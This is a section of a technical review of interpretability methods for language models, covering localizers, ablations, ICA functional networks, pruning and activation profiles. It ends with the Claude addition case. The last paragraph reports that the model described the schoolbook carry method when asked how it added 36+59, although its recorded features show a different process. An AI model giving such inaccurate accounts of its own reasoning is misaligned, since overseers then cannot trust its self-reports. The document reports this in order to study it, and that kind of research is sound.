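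Later studies dropped the alternating blocks, which suit the slow blood signal that a scanner records. A model has no such delay, and when each prompt is a separate run, nothing carries over from one to the next. The order of the prompts therefore makes no difference, and b is the mean in the "on" blocks minus the mean in the "off" blocks, which is the numerator of the t-statistic. The localizer keeps this subtraction and discards the time series. Reducing each input to one number also avoids the error of treating tokens from the same answer as independent measurements.

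In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues also started from contrasted inputs, but they looked for a direction in the model's activations rather than a list of units. They called their method Linear Artificial Tomography, after medical scanning techniques. A researcher might give the model pairs of prompts, one asking it to be honest and the other dishonest, and subtract one activation vector from the other within each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. To score a new text for honesty, the researcher measures how far its activation vector points in that direction.

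Such a direction can include a small contribution from every unit, so it can capture a concept that superposition has spread across so many units that none has a high t-value. Later researchers often simplified the method by using the average difference between the two sets instead of principal component analysis. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), extended the method by having a language model write the contrasting prompts from a description of a trait, such as flattering the user. A localizer is more useful than a direction for testing whether two tasks rely on the same units.

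### Units selective for language

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their inputs from the standard localizer for the brain's language areas. The targets were 240 sentences of twelve words and the controls were 240 strings of twelve made-up words. A made-up word breaks into more tokens than a real one, so the researchers cut every input to at most twelve tokens. They located language-selective units in 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters and ran ablations on ten of them, using three sets of language tests: SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which cover grammar, and GLUE, which covers broader understanding. Averaging the scores they published for the ten models gives the following:

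| Share of units ablated | Score without the language-selective units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50. Ablating the top 1 per cent of Gemma 2B's units lowered its score from 81 to 52. In a demonstration, all five models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" before the ablation. Afterwards, Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool".

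Removing only a few units hurt some models much more than others. Removing 0.125 per cent of units lowered Gemma 2B's scores by an average of 24 points over the three tests, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by less than two. Gemma 2B was also the only model that random ablation hurt badly, losing more than nine points when 1 per cent of its units were removed.

The selected units responded to new sentences much as the brain's language areas do. They were most active on ordinary sentences and less active on scrambled words, sentences with made-up nouns and verbs, equations, and C++ code.

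These results are good evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but weaker evidence that they specialise in language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. But a model without its language-selective units cannot do any task, because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, it receives every task as text. Their ablation therefore can't distinguish units that handle language in particular from units the model needs to read anything at all.

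### Sixty-seven points of grammar

A narrower contrast can show whether different parts of grammar share units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (July 2026), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues ran a separate localizer for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the targets were 1,000 grammatical sentences and the controls were the same sentences with one error each. They took the absolute value of each activation before computing t, so a unit that goes from −1 on the controls to −5 on the targets counts as more active, not less.

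The researchers first checked whether the method gave stable results. When they split the sentence pairs for one phenomenon in half and used each half separately to find units, the two lists shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, whereas random lists would share 1 per cent. Some units have very large or very variable activations whatever the text, and these might have appeared on every list. To test for this, the researchers took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The lists from the two halves then shared 1.03 per cent of their units.

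Ablating the top 1 per cent of units for a phenomenon reduced accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.72, but DeepSeek 7B lost only 0.76, with no consistent pattern across phenomena. So even when the list of units is stable, the model may not depend on them.

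The table shows how many units two phenomena share, as a percentage of the top 1 per cent, for six of BLiMP's twelve categories:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this book", "these books") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject and verb ("the key is", "the keys are") | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Pronoun and what it refers to ("the girl … herself") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
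| Argument structure (which objects a verb can take) | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The first three categories all concern agreement, where the form of one word depends on another. They share 15 to 23 per cent of their units with each other, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for phenomena that do not involve agreement. Quantifiers share fewer units with each other than with the rest of grammar, so the lists do not reflect linguists' grouping of them. No unit appeared on all 67 lists for any model. The most general one, in Gemma, appeared on 52.

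One of the study's controls complicates the result for agreement. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning of a sentence but left it grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. This is lower than the overlap between types of agreement, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues stress, but higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. Some "agreement units" may therefore simply respond to an unexpected noun or verb.

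In Gemma, a multilingual model, the units for subject-verb agreement in Russian and English overlapped by 10 per cent on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2 per cent. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more of these units, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

### Mathematics and other people's beliefs

The method has had less success beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from neuroscience. One is for the multiple demand network, a group of brain regions that become more active as tasks of many kinds get harder. It contrasts hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with easy ones, using numbers between 1 and 20. The other is for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. It contrasts ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph, map or sign that has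 gone out of date.

They reported specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social inference in only four. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was one of the three. Ablating the selected units lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent, while ablating random units did not lower it at all. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy from 48.8 to 39.8 per cent, but ablating random units lowered it about as much, to 39.4. Some models had little accuracy to lose. Falcon 7B scored 24.8 per cent before any ablation, about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

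In the social test, the model had to say where a character would look for an object that someone had moved. When the researchers ablated the identified units, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on false-belief questions, where the character had not seen the move, dropped from 51 to 18 per cent. Ablating random units caused exactly the same drop. Accuracy rose above 96 per cent on questions where the character had seen the move. Either ablation seems to have made the model name the object's real location regardless of what the character knew.

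Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which accept images as well as text), ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. For each localizer, they ablated the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values, the 1 per cent with the lowest, and 15 random sets of the same size. They then ran three social and three mathematical tests.

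Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units did the most damage. Removing the units the researchers selected with sums hurt performance on all three social tests more than removing the units they selected with stories about beliefs.

The ranking method makes the result for the bottom units less puzzling. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but they ranked units by signed t-value, so the bottom of the list contains the units with the most consistently higher activity on the controls. For mathematics, the controls were easy sums, and a unit that is more active on 7 + 5 than on 142 + 187 might well contribute to arithmetic. The finding that the top units did no better than random ones is much harder to explain away, because it held across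 tests and with far larger models than in the original study.

### How the control inputs decide what is found

A t-test picks out any unit whose activation differs between the two sets of inputs, whatever the reason, so the ability being tested for depends on the control inputs. The standard theory-of-mind localizer compares stories about false beliefs, which involve people, with stories about outdated photographs and maps, which usually don't. A unit that responds to people's names would therefore get a high t-value. If the controls were stories about people with true beliefs, the same unit would be about equally active on both sets and would not be selected.

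| Targets | Controls | What largely cancels | What remains besides the intended ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Strings of made-up words | Length | Familiar words, meaning and grammar, all mixed together |
| Hard sums | Easy sums | Format, and any step that both kinds of sum need | The number of digits |
| Stories about false beliefs | Stories about outdated photographs | The idea of out-of-date information | The presence of people |
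| Grammatical sentences | The same sentences with one error | Topic and most of the words | How expected the changed word is |

A control can also be too similar to the target. The contrast between hard and easy sums removes every unit that works equally on both, which may include most of the units that do arithmetic. This matters less in brain studies, which aim to find regions that respond to effort in general. But a language model does the same number of calculations for each token, and nobody has shown that a longer sum demands more effort from it in any comparable sense. This may be one reason the arithmetic localizer has worked so poorly.

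Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried to improve the controls for theory of mind. They wanted to know whether models use the same units to reason about beliefs as they do for pragmatics, the understanding of irony, hints and other unstated meanings. They had GPT-5 write new inputs based on materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies, for a total of 1,400 instead of the usual 20. Some pairs use the same story and differ only in the question. In one, a player in a bargaining game means to offer half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro, and the other player rejects it. The target question asks what the second player believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money that player ends up with.

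Where they had several kinds of target and control, they also tried a stricter statistic. For each unit, they computed t for every pairing of a target set with a control set and kept the lowest value:

m = the smallest t(target set j, control set k) over all j and k

A hypothetical unit that responds to people might have a t-value of 8 when false-belief stories are compared with photograph stories, but only 0.3 when they are compared with plain descriptions of people. Its score is then 0.3, so it is not selected. In practice, the stricter lists shared half to two thirds of their units with the ordinary lists, and ablating the units on the stricter lists had no clearly different effect from ablating those on the ordinary ones.

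The researchers also used an unusual control for ablation, removing an equal number of units with t-values closest to zero instead of random units. This avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units, because units with t-values near zero respond about equally to both conditions of the contrast. It also makes an effect easier to show than a random control would, since a random set may include some units that respond to the task.

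Across 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than ablating the least responsive units did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the drop for theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than the drop from the control ablation. The corresponding figures for pragmatics were 0.30 and 0.07. Taken at face value, about three quarters of each drop would have occurred even with units that showed no preference for the task.

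Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the eight versions separately, and only three clearly or nearly beat the control. Those three used stories about false beliefs and desires or the bargaining game. The researchers then tried two of these ablations on a test of entity tracking, in which a model has to follow where objects are as they move in a text. Performance fell by about as much as on the social tests. The selected units may therefore keep track of who has what, which false-belief stories require, rather than represent minds as such. The study supports the claim that reasoning about beliefs shares some units with pragmatics, but the ablations did not reliably harm performance on pragmatics more than on general language tests.

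### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The clearest evidence so far for separate groups of components comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which did not use a t-test. Han, Andreas and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all of which did well on the tasks, and recorded the activity of MLP neurons rather than residual stream units.

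Their inputs were minimal pairs, in which a small change to the prompt changes the correct answer. An arithmetic pair, for example, might consist of 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by a method called attribution patching:

score = (change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts) × (effect of a small change in that activation on the model's preference between the two answers)

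The second factor is a gradient, which software can calculate for all neurons at once. A t-test may rank a neuron near the top because its activation differs greatly between the two prompts, even if it has no influence on the answer. Attribution patching gives such a neuron a score near zero. The score is an estimate, because it is calculated as if the effect of changing an activation were proportional to the size of the change.

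For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. The researchers then ablated one task's neurons, replacing each activation with its value from the other prompt of the pair, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. They found similar results when they used zeros or averages instead.

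| Domain of the ablated neurons | Average loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Average loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Tasks within a domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect the topic rather than the reasoning. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for example, and social ones mention people and feelings. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but no separation among the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence against the topic explanation, but it is not conclusive, because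 GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models and differs from them in many ways besides its ability to reason. In separate controls for similarity of meaning between prompts, topic also did not explain all of the overlap.

The result for language looks like the opposite of what AlKhamissi and colleagues found. In sample outputs, a model without its language neurons made grammatical errors but kept most of its reasoning ability. The two studies probably identified different kinds of units under the same name. When the two prompts differ only in "key" and "keys", the activity needed to read the rest of the sentence cancels out, and the neurons that remain deal with details of grammar. Very little cancels when the control is a string of made-up words, so the list can include units that every task depends on.

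It is less clear why Han and colleagues got so much better social and mathematical results than Jamaa and colleagues. Han and colleagues used neurons instead of residual-stream units, tighter controls, and a score that takes the model's answer into account, and any of these could explain the difference. Finding out which would require applying both selection methods to the same models and tasks. Until then, a t-test is best treated as a quick way to list candidate components, especially for abilities other than language. With an open model, attribution patching takes little extra computation because it needs only the gradients in addition to the activations.

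## Finding units that become active together

With a localizer, researchers can only find units for abilities they have thought of in advance, because each ability needs its own target and control inputs. Brain researchers don't need to contrast two sets of inputs to find networks of regions that are active together, which they usually call functional networks. Several groups have looked for such networks in language models, usually with **independent component analysis** (ICA), a standard method in brain imaging.

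### How independent component analysis works

ICA starts from a table X of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. It assumes that a small number K of hidden sources produced the whole table. Each source has a time course c, which gives its strength at each token, and a map m, which gives its effect on each unit:

X(token, unit) ≈ c₁(token) · m₁(unit) + … + c_K(token) · m_K(unit)

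Here is an example with four units and invented activations:

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word in a story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A word in a program | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A number in a story | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A number in a program | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Two sources reproduce this table exactly. One is active for program text, with the time course (0, 1, 0, 1) and the map (4, 3, 0, 0). The other is active for numbers, with the time course (0, 0, 1, 1) and the map (0, 3, 4, 1).

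Other pairs also reproduce it, such as the time courses (0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −1, 0) with the maps (2, 3, 2, 0.5) and (2, 0, −2, −0.5). These time courses are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent: whenever the first is 0 or 2, the second has to be 0. In the original pair, knowing whether a token is in a program tells you nothing about whether it is a number. ICA looks for the independent pair, as follows:

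1. Subtract each unit's average, and reduce the columns to K new ones that are uncorrelated and equally variable. This step is called whitening.
2. Search for the combinations of these columns whose values look least like a bell curve. Mixing independent quantities usually makes the result more bell-shaped, so the least bell-shaped combinations are probably unmixed sources. One measure is the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a bell curve. It is 1 for each of the original time courses and 2 for each of the alternatives.
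3. Work out the map of each source, and keep the units whose weight exceeds a cutoff. These units are the network.

With a cutoff of 1.5, the program network contains units 1 and 2, and the number network contains units 2 and 3. A unit can therefore belong to two networks, which ordinary clustering does not allow. Unit 4 belongs to neither, although it responds only to numbers.

In this version the time courses have to be independent. Brain researchers more often use spatial ICA, which requires the maps to be independent. In both versions, the independent factor is called the "sources" and the other factor is called the "mixing matrix", so a network is a row of the mixing matrix in the first version and a row of the source matrix in spatial ICA.

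Researchers have to choose K, the number of groups, because the table doesn't determine it. In *Model connectivity*, Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues chose the number of brain networks by testing how well each grouping predicted the brain activity of a person they had left out. For networks based on correlated activity, the best number was 59, but they used 14 to make the results easier to interpret. ICA also can't find more sources than there are units, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes the same kind of table, can have many more features than units.

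### Whether the same networks recur

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They recorded the output of every MLP after W₂, so their "neurons" are what this report calls units. GPT-2 has 9,216 of them. They extracted ten template networks from the combined recordings of 100 texts of each kind, then ran ICA separately on each of 100 further texts.

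To compare two networks, they divided the number of units in both by the number in either. They counted anything above 0.2 as a match, because networks with that much overlap look similar to the eye. Two networks of 60 units that share 20 would score exactly 0.2. Adding up the matches for all ten templates gives:

| Model | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
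| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

One of Qwen's templates matched at least 55 networks in every kind of text, while two others matched networks almost only in code. In ChatGLM, hardly any network recurred. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread their computation across more networks, so that ten are too few, especially for short texts. That may be right, but they did not repeat the comparison with more networks, so the evidence for recurring networks comes from the two smaller models.

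Networks seem to persist through further training. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compared Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B with their chat versions. They extracted 64 networks from each model and correlated the networks' average activity over the same texts. The best-matching pair of networks had a correlation of 0.95 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen. Each figure is inflated because it is the highest of 4,096 correlations, but the paper reports that independently trained models show no such agreement.

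### What else can make units active together

The activations of two units can rise and fall together even if the units don't affect each other or do the same job. In the example above, units 2 and 3 both respond to numbers, but one might help the model add them while the other helps it format a list. Shared input like this is very common because all the MLPs in a model read from the same residual stream.

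A single unusual token can also create a correlation. Suppose two units have unrelated activations, each with a variance of 1, over 1,000 tokens, except that both reach 100 at the special token that starts the text. That token adds about 10 to each unit's variance and to their covariance, which raises their correlation from about 0 to about 10/11, or 0.91.

Brain researchers have a similar problem with breathing, heartbeat and head movement, which affect many regions at once. Meschke and colleagues examined scans of nine people listening to stories. They used correlated activity to find 14 networks, eight of which had no clear role in understanding the stories. The networks also partly followed signal quality. The signal quality at each point on the brain's surface had a correlation of 0.63 with the average for its network.

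They instead fitted a model at each point in the brain to predict activity from the words of the story, then grouped points with similar fitted weights. The correlation with signal quality fell to 0.08. In a language model, the same approach would help to separate units that respond to the same content from units that share only an extreme value at the first token.

### Switching the networks off

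Ablating a network's units, which Liu and colleagues call masking, can show whether the model needs them. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on each of several tests, then masked either all ten networks, which together contained less than 2 per cent of the units, or a random 15 per cent:

| Test | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
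| Topic of news articles | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

Some of the networks clearly contribute to the model's performance, but co-activity alone does not make a group important. When Liu and colleagues masked the ten networks one at a time on the news test, accuracy fell by more than 2.3 points for only four of them. Masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent, nearly as far as masking all ten.

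The random control does not show why those 36 units matter. The researchers describe centring the activations but not rescaling each unit. Without rescaling, the units whose activations vary most tend to get the largest weights in the maps. Masking such units might damage the model whether or not they work as a group. A better control would mask equally variable units from outside the networks.

The tests also do not show that a network has a particular function. Masking all ten of Qwen's networks reduced its score to zero on five of seven tests. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on some of these, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. When the researchers masked one ChatGLM network, containing 2.6 per cent of the model's units, and asked for a summary of a news story, the model repeated "12,000,000" over and over. To show that a network is specialised, they would need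 to find that masking it harms one ability much more than others. Han and colleagues found this pattern for the neurons they had selected by task.

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks and masking the rest. They conclude that about 10 per cent of units are enough for acceptable performance, but in their results GPT-2 needed between 8 and 34 per cent, depending on the test, to come within a point of its original score. They left the attention blocks intact throughout.

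### Pruning by functional network

If a few networks account for most of a model's performance, a developer might be able to delete the remaining neurons and get a smaller, faster model. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried this with the neurons inside the MLPs in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*. They rescaled every neuron's activity to the same variability and used spatial ICA on one layer at a time, because a whole model has too many neurons for the method. They divided 3,200 encyclopedia texts into groups of 40, extracted 128 networks from each group, and kept every neuron that appeared in at least one network.

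The table compares the result with four other pruning methods on Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. Accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice tests, and lower perplexity is better. The "correction" is a constant that makes up for the average output of the deleted neurons.

| Method | Accuracy, 20% pruned | Perplexity, 20% pruned | Accuracy, 30% pruned | Perplexity, 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
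| Functional networks | 54.2 | 16.4 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Functional networks with correction | 54.3 | 15.8 | 49.0 | 24.1 |
| FLAP | 52.8 | 16.7 | 49.9 | 24.8 |
| FLAP with correction | 53.3 | 16.3 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| LLM-Pruner | 52.0 | 27.3 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| Shortened LLaMA | 52.0 | 25.9 | 43.8 | 244.9 |
| SliceGPT | 44.5 | 60.9 | 35.6 | 177.2 |

The unpruned model had an accuracy of 59.2 and a perplexity of 11.3. Pruning by network was about one point more accurate than FLAP at 20 per cent pruning, but FLAP with its correction was slightly ahead at 30 per cent. On Llama 2 7B, the corrected versions of the two methods differed by 0.1 points at 20 per cent. FLAP is the most informative comparison because it scores components by how much their activations fluctuate, without grouping them. Since it does almost as well, knowing which neurons are active together seems to add little to knowing which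 ones vary a lot.

The number of networks affected the result. In a smaller trial on Vicuna, perplexity fell from 22.3 with 10 networks per layer to 18.9 with 128 and 18.5 with 256, then rose to 20.2 with 512. Liu and colleagues think ICA may have failed to settle on a stable answer with 512. They also note that ICA is a linear method, so it can miss groups of neurons that depend on each other in more complicated ways.

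### Dividing a model into separate modules

ICA networks can overlap, and many neurons belong to none. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead assigned every neuron to exactly one module. They divided the input texts at the same time, so that each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. Their program tries to maximise

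score = (average activation within the modules) × (harmonic mean of the module sizes)

where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts, and the activations are rescaled absolute values. The second factor prevents lopsided divisions. Two modules with 50 neurons and 50 texts each have a harmonic mean of 2,500, but if one has 99 of each and the other has one of each, it is only 2. The program starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

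On three Qwen2.5 models, this method scored higher than five standard clustering methods, which is expected because it was the only one designed to maximise the score. A fairer test used the average activity of each module to predict which of seven kinds of text the model was processing. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for the best of the other methods. The comparison did not include random groups of neurons, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy depends on finding good modules.

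Yu and colleagues had a language model name each module from the texts that activated it most. With the 3-billion-parameter model's neurons in 10 modules, one was named for algorithmic programming. With 20, that module split into narrower ones, including one for debugging and one for systems software. These names describe only when the neurons are active, because the paper's main experiments do not mask any module to test what it does. Assigning each neuron to a single module also hides that many neurons respond to unrelated things.

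### Matching groups of units to brain networks

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, asked whether groups of units in a model behave like known networks in the human brain. They took a story that 59 people had listened to in a brain scanner and gave its transcript to BERT, an early language model from Google, and to three generations of Llama. They averaged each unit's activations over the words spoken during each scan, then smoothed the result to imitate the slow blood signal that the scanner records.

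The researchers then summarised all the units of a model with 64 typical time courses. They used dictionary learning, a relative of ICA that describes each unit with as few time courses as possible. After assigning each unit to its most heavily weighted time course, they used the 64 time courses to predict the signal in every voxel and compared the resulting brain maps with 17 known brain networks. One time course in Llama 3, for example, was associated with higher activity in the brain's language network and lower activity in part of the visual cortex. Most of the maps involved several brain networks at once.

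Such a match means that the activity of a group of units and the activity of a brain region both tracked something in the same story. It does not show that they process it in the same way. It also does not show that the model uses those units, because Sun and colleagues did not mask any units. They also argue that more advanced models are organised more consistently, because the correlations among Llama 3's time courses with the same brain labels were much more uniform than those in the older models. That comparison covers a single pairing of brain networks, for which Llama 3 had only three time courses and therefore three correlations.

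## Establishing when a single component switches on and off

Localizers and independent component analysis both produce lists of components, sometimes more than a thousand long, but these lists don't show what any one component responds to. A unit on a "language" list might respond to plural nouns, the ends of sentences or any familiar word. To find out, researchers have to study the unit alone, over many texts, and work out which inputs switch it on and which leave it off.

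### The activation profile

An **activation profile** records how one component behaves over a large body of text. Suppose a researcher suspects that a feature stands for dogs. The researcher usually starts with the passages where the feature is most active, then looks at examples from the rest of the range, down to activations barely above zero. The next step is to try near misses, which are texts that resemble the strongest examples but aren't about dogs, such as passages about wolves, cat food or hot dogs. If the feature is also active for wolves, the label "dogs" is too narrow.

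The last part of the profile is the feature's effect on the output. Software multiplies the feature's output direction by the weights that turn the model's final vector into a score for each token. The result shows which tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely.

The displays that Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude's features contain everything except the near misses, which someone has to find or write for each feature. They found features in the early and late layers easiest to label. Many early features respond to one token or a few similar ones, so the text examples are enough, and many late features promote one particular token, so the output words are enough. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so to label them the researchers also looked at the other features connected to them.

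### Why the strongest examples mislead

If a component responds to several unrelated things, its strongest examples may all show just one of them. Ameisen and colleagues found such a feature when they gave a model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The feature was active on Jordan's name, but more strongly active on the word "synergy". A label based on its strongest examples would not have explained why it was active in a sentence about basketball. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the more general point that the concept in a label depends largely on which kind of activation happens to appear among the top examples.

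The strongest examples of a component's activity may show only one of several related things it responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes images generated to activate a feature in an image model to different degrees. Images that activated it weakly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. A tennis ball always appeared in the images that activated it strongly, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would think the feature responded just to tennis balls. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports similar shifts in language models, where the subject of the texts changed between the lower edge, the middle and the upper edge of a neuron's range.

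A learned feature's strongest activation can be unrelated to its meaning, because features can activate unusually strongly on the special token that starts a text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" that reached 156 on that token. Steering with the feature still changed the model's output in line with the label, so the label was useful even though the highest activation did not fit it. The same study found features that were active on over 90 per cent of all tokens, and ten well-chosen examples could make such a feature look selective for almost anything.

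Weak activations should count for less than strong ones. A component adds its output direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so a weak activation usually changes less in the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also note that small activations often have no single meaning. A sensible compromise is to sample from the whole range but draw more examples from the stronger part.

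### Specificity and sensitivity

Once a researcher has a label in mind for a component, they can test it with two measures. **Specificity** is the share of cases with the component on in which the labeled concept is present. **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the concept present in which the component is on.

Here are some invented counts for the dog feature, from 100,000 tokens of text:

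| | Token refers to a dog | Token does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature off | 40 | 99,880 | 99,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Specificity comes from the first row. The feature is on at 80 tokens, and 60 of those refer to a dog, so the specificity is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Sensitivity comes from the first column. The feature is on at 60 of the 100 tokens that refer to a dog, so the sensitivity is 60 per cent.

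Doctors use "specificity" differently, to mean how often a test is negative in people without the disease. By that definition the dog feature would score 99,880/99,900, or 99.98 per cent. But a feature that was on at 80 random tokens would score about 99.92 per cent, so the medical measure is useless for rare concepts.

Both numbers depend on how active a component has to be before it counts as on. Suppose the researcher counts only activations above half the maximum, which leaves 24 references to dogs and one other token. Specificity rises to 24/25, or 96 per cent, while sensitivity falls to 24 per cent. Looking only at the strongest examples is like setting a very high threshold, so it nearly always makes a component appear more specific than it is.

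Specificity also takes much less work to measure. In this example it requires 80 judgements, one for each token at which the feature is on. To measure sensitivity, someone has to find the references to dogs that the feature missed, which could be anywhere in the other 99,920 tokens. Most published profiles consist of texts in which the component is on, so they contain no evidence about sensitivity.

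### The sum 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues did not need to sample inputs when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they ran the model on every one and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They then plotted each feature's activations on a 100 by 100 grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The grid shows exactly which of these sums activate the feature.

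The shapes on the maps made the features fairly easy to tell apart:

| When the feature is on | Shape on the map |
|---|---|
| One of the numbers ends in 9 | Thin stripes, ten apart |
| One of the numbers is near 57 | One broad stripe |
| The numbers end in 6 and 9 | A regular grid of dots |
| The numbers are near 36 and near 60 | A single patch |
| The sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonal lines, ten apart |
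| The sum is near 92 | One broad diagonal band |

The model works out the answer along two main routes at once. On one route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. On the other, which handles approximate sizes, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Together, "ends in 5" and "near 92" make 95 the obvious candidate.

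Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", **lookup table features**, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for the model to need them. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. If the two numbers contribute separately, the total for a + b is u(a) + v(b), where u and v are the two contributions. It follows that

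[u(6) + v(9)] + [u(7) + v(8)] = [u(6) + v(8)] + [u(7) + v(9)]

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. So a feature that is on for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 must also be on for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, neither of which ends in 5. No feature can therefore pick out every sum ending in 5 directly from the separate numbers, and the lookup features supply the intermediate step.

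To check that the model depends on these features, the researchers reversed some of them. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the ones-digit route became inactive, while the rough-size route stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). When they reversed the features for 9 instead, the same pattern would have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. It is safer to conclude that the model handles the last digit and the rough size by largely separate routes.

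When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is the method taught in schools, not the one seen in the recordings, so asking a model what it did can't replace recording it.

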